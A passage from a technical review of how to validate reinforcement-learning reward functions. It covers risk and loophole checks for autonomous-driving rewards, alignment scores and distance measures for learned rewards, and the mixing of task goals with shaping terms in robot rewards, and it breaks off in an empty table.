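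### How much risk a reward allows

A crash penalty of 0.5 would pass the ordering check just as well as one of 50. The risk check tells them apart. It needs three trajectories: a safe option, and the good and bad outcomes of a gamble. Here the safe option is to stay parked, and the gamble is to drive. The designer finds the probability of success p at which both have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

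With returns of 10, 0 and −50, this becomes 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6. The car that succeeds on 90% of its drives beat the parked car in the earlier example because 90% is above 5/6.

Knox and colleagues convert the probability into the distance driven per crash. At p = 5/6 there are five successful drives for each crash, and the drive that ends in a crash covers half a route. The general formula is

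distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

which gives 5.5 route lengths. On a 10 km route, the reward favours driving over staying parked as long as the car averages more than 55 km between crashes. The reward fails if people would not accept that crash rate, and the remedy is to change its weights.

The ratio p / (1 − p) can also be calculated directly from the returns:

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

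The numerator is the loss from crashing compared with staying parked, and the denominator is the gain from succeeding. Only their ratio matters, so multiplying the whole reward by 100 doesn't make it safer.

Knox and colleagues base their human standard on police-reported collisions in the United States. Drivers aged 16 and 17 travel the shortest distance per collision of any age group. Dividing that distance by 37, an estimate of how many times alcohol multiplies the risk, gives a rough distance per collision for drunk drivers of that age. Since US law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving, the two figures give a very rough idea of how much collision risk society tolerates.

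None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. Seven had already ranked a certain crash above staying parked. The other two break even at these distances:

| Task | Success | Parked | Crash | p | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.835 | 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd | −31.42 | −120 | −2,342 | 0.962 | 1.02 km |

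Discounting would not have rescued the intersection reward. At γ = 0.99, the same method gives about 0.14 km per crash.

According to Knox and colleagues, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager would be acceptable even under the stricter reward. Their comparison implies that a drunk teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 km and a sober one once every 75,000 km. On a 10 km route with a return of 10 for success and 0 for staying parked, the crash return would have to be about −2,000 to match the drunk teenager's rate or −75,000 to match the sober one's, far below the −50 in the example.

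These distances are break-even points rather than predictions. Under either reward, a car that can drive without crashing earns more by doing so. The reward is dangerous when the best available policy is still unsafe, because it then favours driving anyway. The comparison with people is rough, since police reports miss minor collisions and the tasks range from a 20-metre turn to a town route, but a tenfold error in the estimates would not close a 2,000-fold gap.

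Training code can also change a correct penalty. Knox lists clipping as a common trap and gives the example of a reward of 1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the code clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes −1, and the break-even distance falls from about a million route lengths per crash to 1.5.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all outcomes in money, so that designers don't have to guess the weights. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a completed drive is worth, say, $20 and a fatal crash costs $11.6 million, driving breaks even with staying parked at 580,000 completed drives per fatal crash. Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had used such a reward for driving.

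### The objection to heavy crash penalties

Heavy crash penalties may teach a car not to move. An untrained agent crashes often, so it may correctly learn that it is not yet safe enough to drive. It then stays parked, gets no more practice and never improves. This is a reason to keep the penalty low.

The trouble is that no fixed penalty suits an agent throughout training. With a return of 10 for success and 0 for staying parked, driving is worthwhile only if the crash penalty is below 10q / (1 − q), where q is the agent's current probability of success:

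| Probability of success | Driving beats staying parked if the crash penalty is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 15 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 990 |
| 99.9% | 9,990 |

A penalty of 10 keeps a beginner driving but hardly discourages a better driver from taking risks. With a penalty of 2,000, neither the beginner nor the driver who succeeds 99% of the time would drive.

Knox and colleagues reply that the specification should use the true penalty from the start and never depend on how well the agent drives. The training reward can begin with a lower penalty and raise it to the true value as the agent improves. Because the shaping is temporary, the final reward has the same optimal policies as the specification. They also suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, which removes much of the need for a low penalty.

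The reply shows that a lenient training reward does not require a lenient specification, but it does not show that the method works. An agent could learn reckless habits while the penalty for crashing is small and then be slow to unlearn them. Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to demonstrate successful learning from a reward that passes the first three checks.

*LearningFlow* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It uses a language model to propose driving rewards for different stages of training. Its sample analysis for the very start of training recommends a large collision penalty and a progress reward small enough not to outweigh it. This is the risky situation described in the objection, although the progress reward gives the car some reason to move.

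### Loopholes that an agent can learn

The loophole check requires a trained agent. The designer watches for repeated undesirable behaviour. To test whether the reward encourages it, they take a trajectory that contains the behaviour, change it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and compare the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole, which the designer can fix by removing the part of the reward that encourages the behaviour.

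This test distinguishes a bad reward from a failure to learn. If the corrected trajectory has the higher return, the reward ranks this behaviour correctly and the agent has failed to learn it.

Knox and colleagues found one loophole in the driving papers, in the racing game. The developers reported that their cars did not follow the best line because they always tried to stay in the middle of the track. One version of the reward was

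r = v(cos α − d)

where v is the car's speed along the track, α is the angle between the car and the track, and d is its distance from the middle. Suppose a car cuts a corner to save time. Its speed at each step, added up over the lap, gives the length of the track, however fast it drives. Without discounting, the quicker lap therefore earns nothing extra for speed and loses reward whenever d is above zero. The slower lap down the middle has the higher return, so the reward has a loophole.

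The driving papers contained no spectacular loopholes like the one in Coast Runners. Knox and colleagues think this is because the designers tuned their rewards by trial and error, which would have exposed any blatant loophole. Subtle loopholes, which lower performance without ruining it, are more likely to go undetected.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the same field and objects that checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. It found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and suggests that programs that automatically generate critical traffic scenarios could be a first step towards one. The objection applies most strongly to this check, because it depends on someone noticing the behaviour. It applies less to the ordering and risk checks, which take a few lines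 of arithmetic.

### Missing and redundant attributes

To find missing attributes, the designer lists every outcome that matters to the people affected and compares the list with the reward. A reward that counts only progress and collisions, for example, gives the same return to a smooth drive and one full of violent braking if the two match on progress and collisions.

Knox and colleagues list eight attributes for driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. All ten rewards they studied closely lacked at least one of these attributes, by a judgement they call highly subjective. The rewards most often included time, collisions and progress.

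The remedy is to add what is missing, but even progress is hard to measure well. The fraction of the route completed is an obvious measure, but it can give the same score to a better and a worse service. A taxi service that always stops exactly halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels. Obeying the law is also hard to measure, because the penalties include fines, lost time and prison sentences, and there is no obvious way to convert between them.

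To check for redundancy, the designer looks for outcomes that the reward counts twice. A driving reward might penalise both collisions and repair costs, which both include crash damage to the car. The collision penalty also covers injuries, and repair costs also cover parts worn out by hard driving. The designer can split the collision penalty into injuries, damage to other property and damage to the car, then drop the last part because the repair costs already include it. Redundancy is only a warning, as the combined weights may still happen to be right, but it makes them harder to interpret.

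*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns this into an algorithm. The designer draws a graph of which outcomes cause which others and assigns each outcome a measurement cost. An outcome counts as covered if the reward includes it or if everything that directly causes it is covered. For instance, if fuel and tolls fully determine the cost of a trip, the reward can include either the trip cost or both fuel and tolls. The algorithm finds the set with the lowest total measurement cost that covers every outcome the designer cares about.

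This removes duplicates, but it may also replace an outcome with its causes, which is a step towards rewarding methods. One of Shi and Knox's examples measures collisions by peak acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). A car that hits a pedestrian at low speed may barely register on either, while braking hard to prevent a collision would register strongly. Designers who use the framework should therefore run the shaping check on the result.

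### Trial and error and incomplete descriptions

For the trial-and-error check, the designer asks why the reward has its present form. It is a warning sign if someone adjusted the reward after disliking how a trained agent behaved, and kept the version that made the agent perform better. Knox and colleagues argue that a reward specifies a problem, so designers should not change it to suit one candidate solution. Such tuning also causes the overfitting described earlier. Training length can contribute, since they suspect that designers train longer with the final reward than they did during tuning, and so use it in conditions they never tested.

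Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error:

- A designer may tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true one, because shaping is part of the solution.
- A designer may revise the true reward after the agent's behaviour reveals something about what people want, provided that the revision only makes the reward measure this better.

The same change to a reward can be acceptable or not depending on the reason for it, so applying this check requires a record of the design process as well as the formula. For example, if a trained car brakes late and frightens its passengers, the designer can legitimately add comfort to the reward if they had forgotten about it. But if the car refuses to move, lowering the crash penalty to fix that is not legitimate unless the designer decides that crashes really matter less.

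The last check is whether a description of the problem includes the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the duration of a time step. If any is missing, the designer may not have thought the problem through. The remedy is to write them all out and explain the choices. Only one of the ten papers gave all four.

These details can change the meaning of a reward. In the intersection task, Knox and colleagues assume a time limit of 20 seconds, so a parked car loses 0.01 on each of 100 steps, for a return of −1. The paper also includes scenarios with a limit of 60 seconds, where a parked car gets −3. If the other returns stay the same, the break-even distance falls from 0.11 km per crash to 0.05 km. The longer limit increases the penalty for waiting, so the reward favors driving over staying parked even at a higher crash rate.

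### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Several recent driving rewards have the same problems. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), an agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. The episode continues after a crash, so an agent that crashes once and then reaches its goal gets 0.25, more than the 0 it would get for staying parked. But these agents drive only in simulation, so the real-world standard applies to them less directly.

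*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision at an intersection. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The table shows the risk check for the arrival and crash rewards alone, assuming that a parked car gets 0 and that a crash ends the drive halfway.

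| Reward | Arrive | Crash | Route lengths per crash at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play in simulation | 1 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| Intersection | 100 | −50 | 1.0 |
| Urban driving, hitting a vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0.9 |
| Urban driving, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 1.1 |
| Worked example above | 10 | −50 | 5.5 |

The intersection and urban rewards also contain terms such as speed, progress and smoothness, which would change these figures. But the rewards and penalties at the end of the drive do very little to rule out dangerous driving. On these alone, the urban reward gives a car that completes three successful drives for every five collisions with pedestrians or cyclists the same score as a car that never drives.

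Some recent reward functions penalize crashes more heavily. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a crash penalty of about 3,000. Whether that is enough depends on how much reward the car can earn on its other steps.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) changes the structure of the reward instead. It scores driving in chunks of 32 steps (3.2 seconds), and a collision replaces the whole chunk's return with −5. Progress during the chunk can't offset the crash, which fixes the flaw that caused most of the failures in the audit. A long drive with a late crash could still score higher than staying parked, since progress from earlier chunks would still count.

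Shaping remains common too. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) penalises distance from the lane centre and gives a bonus for braking when there is a hazard. A car could in principle earn that bonus by approaching hazards just to brake. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) catalogues many other terms that reward or penalise the car on most steps, including a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would also earn.

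These examples show that researchers still publish rewards with the problems the audit identified. They aren't a representative sample, so we can't tell from them whether the share of flawed rewards has fallen since the audit.

### A similar check for learned rewards

Knox and colleagues say that all the checks except the one for trial-and-error design also apply to rewards learned from data. A learned reward can still overfit, though, as one designed by trial and error can. Recent work on robots shows why learned rewards need checking.

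*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models, neural networks that use a robot's camera images to score how well the robot followed an instruction. Developers usually trust a reward model if it scores successes above failures and the robot succeeds more often after training with it. The paper shows that a reward model can pass both tests and still have a serious fault.

The robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed after training with a reward model called Robometer and with the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

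| Training reward | Change in success, in percentage points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer scored a success higher than a failure about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure was high because in most failures the robot achieved almost nothing and got a low score. The same pattern appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with Robometer but only to 10.0% with the simulator's record.

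Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for training that penalises large changes to the policy. Under the best policy for this objective, the frequency of each outcome is

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(score / β)

where β controls how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. Suppose successes and wrong drawers both score 0.6, other failures score 0.2 and β is 0.4. If the outcomes start at 17%, 14% and 69%, they end at about 30%, 25% and 45%. Successes and wrong drawers both become more common because both outscore the failures that they replace.

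This suggests checking, before training, whether any bad outcome among the untrained policy's attempts scores higher than the outcomes it could replace. Luo and colleagues report that the prediction held in all nine of their studies. They also found a fix that needs no labelled examples. They scored each attempt again on images with the objects not named in the instruction back in their original places, so the robot earned nothing for moving the wrong one. With this reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points while success rose by 14.1.

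The work by Luo and colleagues closely resembles the ordering check, though they do not present it as an application of the eight checks. The wrong drawer corresponds to the crash, and the robot that achieves little to the parked car. In both cases, comparing the bad outcome only with success would miss the problem.

This check depends on the learner, unlike the ordering check. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube but sometimes stacked a decoy. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the correct one. Luo and colleagues tried three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that training with Robometer would make decoy stacking more common in only one. In that arrangement it rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two training eliminated it. The reward model was the same in all three, so a designer would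 have to repeat this check for each new starting policy and arrangement.

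## Measuring how far a reward agrees with human preferences

The ordering check only passes or fails a reward, so it doesn't show a designer partial improvements. If a reward puts three pairs of drives in the wrong order and a higher crash penalty corrects two of them, the reward still fails. The check also gives the same result to a reward with one small error and one that gets almost everything backwards. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which turns the same comparisons into a score from −1 to 1.

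### How the score works

A person looks at pairs of trajectories and judges which one in each pair is better, or that they are equally good. The designer then calculates both returns under the reward and discount factor being checked. Each pair falls into one of these groups:

- Concordant: the trajectory the person prefers has the higher return.
- Discordant: it has the lower return.
- Tied: the returns are equal but the person has a preference, or the person is indifferent but the returns differ.

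The score is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of concordant pairs and Q the number of discordant ones. X counts the pairs tied only in their returns, and Y those tied only in the person's judgement. The formula is Kendall's τ-b, a version of the rank correlation that Booth and colleagues used to compare learners, with an adjustment for ties.

For example, suppose a car has a 10 km route, and the reward is 1 per kilometre and −8 for a crash. A person compares five pairs:

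| Preferred | Rejected | Returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth drive to the destination | Staying parked | 10 and 0 | Concordant |
| Smooth drive to the destination | Crash after 5 km | 10 and −3 | Concordant |
| Staying parked | Crash after 5 km | 0 and −3 | Concordant |
| Staying parked | Crash after 9 km | 0 and 1 | Discordant |
| Smooth drive to the destination | Jerky drive to the destination | 10 and 10 | Tied |

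Here P = 3, Q = 1, X = 1 and Y = 0, so the score is 2/√20, or about 0.45. The next table shows how the score changes with the reward.

| Reward | P | Q | X | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per km, −4 for a crash | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 per km, −8 for a crash | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1 per km, −12 for a crash | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| As above, and −0.5 for a jerky drive | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rewards all disagree with the person somewhere, but the score shows that each is better than the one before.

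A perfect score shows agreement only on the pairs compared. Under the last reward, a crash after 5 km returns −7, so a car that completes 42% of its drives and crashes halfway on the rest has a higher average return than a parked car. A person's disagreement with this ranking shows only if they compare staying parked with a gamble, which the coefficient allows. Muslimani and colleagues apply it to the earlier example, in which the reward ranks a mixture of 90% successful drives and 10% crashes above staying parked. Adding a guaranteed success and a guaranteed crash gives four options and six pairs. A person who would rather stay parked than accept the mixture disagrees with the reward on one pair, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

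The adjustment for ties raises the scores of sparse rewards. A reward that orders half the pairs correctly and gives equal returns on the other half scores 0.71 rather than 0.5. A reward of 1 for success could therefore score well without ranking failures by how bad they are.

### What the score requires

A designer only has to add up rewards along existing trajectories to compute the score. This doesn't require training a policy on the reward under test, so the result doesn't depend on a learner. It also doesn't require knowing the true reward, because the person's judgements take its place.

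The trajectories need to show varied behaviour. If they are all similar, the score can miss the reward's errors on other behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues generated theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards, and suggest human demonstrations as another source.

They also tested how many trajectories are enough in Hungry Thirsty. They scored 54 rewards using 1,200 trajectories, then again using smaller samples, and compared the resulting rankings of the rewards. The average Kendall's τ was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. A person could manage to rank 12 trajectories, but in this test the trajectories were ranked by the task metric, so their rankings contained no human mistakes.

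A score that takes so little compute can also be used to filter reward functions. The system in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) has a language model write many reward functions, computes an alignment coefficient for each, and trains agents only on the highest-scoring ones. A vision-language model then compares the trained agents in pairs, and the system stores the resulting preferences, so not all of its preferences come from humans.

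### Distances between reward functions

Earlier measures compare one reward function with another. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) wanted to evaluate learned rewards without training a policy on them, because training can hide errors. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A and looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

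Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Shaping that raises the reward for entering a state also lowers the average reward for leaving it, and the added terms make these two changes cancel. The method then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and opposite ones a distance of 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward, as long as the sample covers the steps the optimal policies take.

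Randomly paired states can form impossible steps, such as a car jumping between two towns. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate on steps unlike its training data. It proposes an alternative, DARD, that accounts for how the environment moves from state to state. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also warns that rewards for impossible steps are often arbitrary and can distort the comparison.

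In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) defined a family of distances that are 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They proved that these distances give both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for that regret to be low. In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

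The exact distance is harder to estimate in larger environments. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm that must touch a target, Skalse and colleagues compared the standard reward with a version that differed only by potential-based shaping. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The test rewards still ranked in the expected order, with the reversed reward furthest from the standard one at 1.71.

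All these measures need a reference reward. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest comparing learned rewards with one another, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be right. This is little help to someone writing the first reward for a new task, who may have only an expert's opinions about example trajectories. The alignment coefficient can be computed from those opinions, but it ignores how far apart the returns are, and a high score on a few pairs does not limit regret elsewhere.

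### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues studied 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to test whether the score helps reward designers. Participants saw two Hungry Thirsty rewards at a time and chose the one that better matched a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each participant did this with the rewards alone, with the alignment scores added, and with both the scores and a chart of the two rankings. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better on the task metric, averaged over three learning algorithms and a range of settings.

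| Help given | Correct choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and scores | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, scores and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

Muslimani and colleagues summarise this as 41% more successful selections and a workload 1.5 times lower. Without the score, 55% of participants did no better than chance, though three chose perfectly. Participants took about half as long with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison excluded the time needed to produce the expert's ranking.

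In this study, Muslimani and colleagues used the task metric as the "expert" that ranked the trajectories, and used the same metric to determine which choices were correct. The study therefore shows that designers benefit from a score based on an accurate ranking, but it does not show how well a real expert's judgements would work.

The choices were also between very unequal rewards. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward had fewer than 2 steps without hunger per episode, while agents trained on the better one had 30 to 52. Identifying a hopeless reward is useful, especially when half the participants could not do it unaided, but choosing between two reasonable rewards is a harder test.

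### Tuning rewards for a lunar lander

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a more realistic task: setting reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a program must land a spacecraft on a pad by controlling its engines. The eight weights covered changes in distance, speed, tilt and leg contact; the use of two kinds of engine; crashes; and safe landings.

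A domain expert had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change to the weights, all participants saw the returns of both trajectories in each pair. Six also saw the alignment coefficient, which summarised information the other five already had, so any benefit came from having that information as a single number.

The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward using the SAC algorithm and ran 125 test landings. On average, the agents landed on the pad 63% of the time for participants who had seen the score and 20% for those who had not. Participants who had seen the score also reported about 30% lower workload. They adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

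| Alignment score of final reward | Participant saw the score | Landed on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99.2% | 89 |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% | 80 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% | 19 |
| 0.73 | Yes | 16.8% | 55 |
| 0.68 | No | 0% | 8 |
| 0.64 | No | 99.2% | 86 |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% | 5 |
| 0.61 | No | 0% | 21 |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% | 16 |
| 0.41 | No | 0% | 54 |
| 0.24 | No | 0% | 79 |

The evidence that the score helps is weak. Only one of the five participants without it produced a reward that worked, so that group's average depends entirely on that person's result. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test for improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The group with the score also reported slightly more experience in reward design, though the difference was not significant. Participants with the score made between 5 and 89 adjustments and the others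 made between 8 and 86, so the averages of 44 and 50 are almost uninformative. The domain expert was one of the paper's authors, who judged the clips without seeing any rewards or other numbers.

The individual results suggest that the score works well for detecting gross errors. The three lowest-scoring reward functions gave the lander positive reward for moving away from the pad or for crashing, which look like sign errors. Between 0.61 and 0.75, however, the score barely predicted success. Lunar Lander's default reward scored only 0.62, yet agents trained on it landed on the pad every time.

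Part of the mismatch comes from how the study measured success. The alignment coefficient evaluates a reward as a specification, but the landing rate depends on what SAC learned from the reward, so it also tests the reward as a training aid. The participant whose reward scored 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. The resulting landing rate of 16.8% isn't enough to tell whether SAC had trouble learning from such a sparse reward or the specification was wrong, since it gives the same reward for a safe landing on or off the pad.

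### Learning a reward from the comparisons

Participants still needed dozens of adjustments with the score, so Muslimani and colleagues also automated the search for weights. The original coefficient is unsuitable for this because it changes only when a pair changes order. A small change to a weight usually leaves it the same, which gives a gradient-based algorithm no direction to follow. Their smooth version, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

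y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 otherwise. The tanh function turns the difference between the returns into a number between −1 and 1, and α controls how sharply. Training minimises 1 minus this average. As α grows, each pair counts as nearly 1 or −1, and the average approaches the original coefficient if there are no ties.

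The usual method for learning rewards from preferences minimises a cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the current reward gives the rejected trajectory a return 3 higher than the preferred one. With α = 1, the gradient with respect to this difference has a magnitude of about 0.95 for the cross-entropy loss and about 0.01 for Soft-TAC. With Soft-TAC, a mistaken judgement by the person therefore has little effect on the learned reward, but so does a correct judgement when the current reward is badly wrong.

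Muslimani and colleagues prove that if the preferences contain no errors and at least one available reward agrees with every pair, then for very large α the best rewards under Soft-TAC are exactly those that agree with every pair. They also prove that errors do not change the optimum if each label is more likely to be right than wrong. These proofs do not directly cover the experiments, which used α = 1.

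Shi and Knox take a stricter approach. They keep all the reward weights that preserve a given ordering of trajectories, then ask further questions to narrow the set. The remaining weights are guaranteed to agree with the answers, but a mistaken answer could rule out the right weights.

The table compares agents trained on learned rewards with agents trained on each environment's default reward. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and Gran Turismo 7 is a racing game.

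| Task | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

The difference between the two methods was statistically significant only in Gran Turismo. In the other three tasks, both methods fell well short of the default reward. The preferences for fast driving came from lap times rather than from people.

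In that task the algorithms learned only the weight for progress along the track, while the other weights stayed fixed. Soft-TAC set it to about 7 and cross-entropy to about 0.5. The resulting rewards had almost identical alignment scores, 0.97 and 0.965, but agents trained with them had clearly different lap times.

Another experiment used people's rankings of driving videos to learn rewards for aggressive and timid racing. With Soft-TAC, the aggressive agents averaged 24 collisions and the timid ones averaged 1, so the rewards produced distinct styles. But the timid rewards had alignment scores of about −0.27, so they contradicted the stated preferences more often than they matched them.

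## Why a blended reward hides what its designer wanted

Most published rewards combine outcomes and hints in one weighted sum. A reader who sees only the sum can't tell which terms the designer valued for their own sake and which were added to help an algorithm learn.

### A reward for a four-legged robot

The reward in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) has 16 terms and trains a four-legged robot to walk at a commanded speed and turning rate. The table sorts the terms by their likely role, which is a judgement and not the paper's own classification.

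| Likely role | Terms and weights |
|---|---|
| Outcome | matching the commanded speed (5), matching the commanded turning rate (5) |
| Hint | gait pattern (10), time each foot spends in the air (5), foot clearance (5), differences in air time between feet (−1), distance from reference joint angles (−0.75) |
| Unclear | joint torque (−0.0005), joint speed (−0.015), joint acceleration (−0.0002), abrupt changes of action (−1.5), foot slip (−1), foot force (−0.00002), body tilt (−5), body rocking (−2), exceeding joint limits (−100) |

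An operator would notice if the robot ignored a command, but has no obvious reason to care how long each foot stays in the air. Other reward terms are less clear and could be either part of the task or a training aid. For example, body tilt matters to the operator if the robot carries a camera or a parcel, but otherwise staying level may just be a good way to avoid falling.

The torque penalty has at least three plausible purposes, and each would call for a different term in a specification:

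- If the designer wants to save energy, the reward should measure the power drawn from the battery, which also depends on how fast the joints move.
- If the designer wants to reduce wear, sudden peaks may matter more than the average.
- If the penalty only makes learning smoother, its correct weight in the specification is zero.

The purpose of the torque penalty matters when someone reuses the reward on a robot that carries heavy loads. If the penalty represents energy use, the robot should weigh the extra energy against the value of the delivery. If the penalty was a training aid, it now only discourages the robot from doing its job.

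The weights alone do not settle whether the gait term is part of the task or a training aid. The speed term gives 5 × e^(−error), so a robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 metre per second gets 1.84 instead of 5, a loss of 3.16. If the gait term runs from 0 to 1 before weighting, a robot that walks at exactly the right speed with the wrong gait can lose 10. If the reward were a specification, it would make the gait about three times as important as moving. A designer is unlikely to want that, which suggests that the gait term is a hint, but this inference depends on knowing what robots are for.

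Weights also depend on units. *Around the World* (2026), which trains a 270-gram robot, multiplies squared torque by −10. That weight is 20,000 times as large as the one in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, but its motors are presumably much weaker. The penalty would be 0.004 for a joint exerting 0.02 newton metres under the first reward, and 0.005 for a joint exerting 10 newton metres under the second.

Other designers don't agree on the role of these terms either. Rewards for the time a foot spends in the air also appear in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), *MPC-Injection* (2026) and *SSR* (2026), which trains a humanoid. Their formulas differ, but each has a weight and a reference time.

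| Reward | Weight | Reference time | How the designers present the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Around the World* | 1.2 | 0.5 s | under "tracking and task" |
| *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* | 5.0 | 0.3 s | in a reward meant to achieve a stable periodic gait, among other aims |
| *MPC-Injection* | 0.75 | 0.245 s | in the "fully reward-shaped" version of the task |
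| *SSR* | −2.0 | 0.4 s | under the locomotion reward |

A step that keeps one foot off the ground for 0.6 seconds adds 0.12 to the first reward and subtracts 0.4 from the last. Both choices may be sensible because the robots differ, but the same kind of term is part of the task in one paper and shaping in another.

No closer reading of the formula could recover the designer's split. If R is the published reward and F is any function at all, then

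R = (R − F) + F

so R could be the goal R − F with the hint F added. Suppose one policy scores 90 for tracking commands and loses 20 for torque, and another scores 80 and loses 5. The blended reward prefers the second policy, by 75 to 70. A designer who cares about torque at that price would agree, while one who added the penalty as a training aid would prefer the first. Both designers publish the same reward.

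### What practitioners report

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward within the past year, and 22 had used trial and error on their most recent one. The respondents came from two companies' AI research divisions and two US universities, and half had last worked on a robotics task.

Their other answers help explain how goals and hints become mixed. When writing the first version, 15 thought about how the agent would learn and 13 drew on knowledge of how it should behave, but only 10 specified a performance objective. Fifteen started from a reward that someone else had written, so they may have inherited hints meant for another person's learner. (Respondents could choose several answers.)

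Respondents also had mixed reasons for changing the reward later. Seven had changed it to close a loophole, which corrects the specification. Thirteen had changed it to help an agent that had stopped improving, which makes it a better training aid. When a single function serves both purposes, both kinds of edit alter the same numbers, and the final version doesn't show which edit served which purpose.

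The survey is small and relies on the respondents' memory and their own understanding of the terms. It supports the claim that trial and error is common among practitioners like these, but the 92% figure comes from only 24 invited practitioners, so it is weak evidence of the exact share in the field.

### Thirty experts design a reward

Booth and colleagues observed the process directly by giving 30 people an hour each to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty. Participants qualified as experts if they had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. The group included 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 master's students and 1 postdoctoral researcher. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and had to run at least three training sessions. They talked aloud as they worked while an experimenter took notes,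 and submitted their best combination five minutes before the end.

| Finding | Participants | Measure |
|---|---|---|
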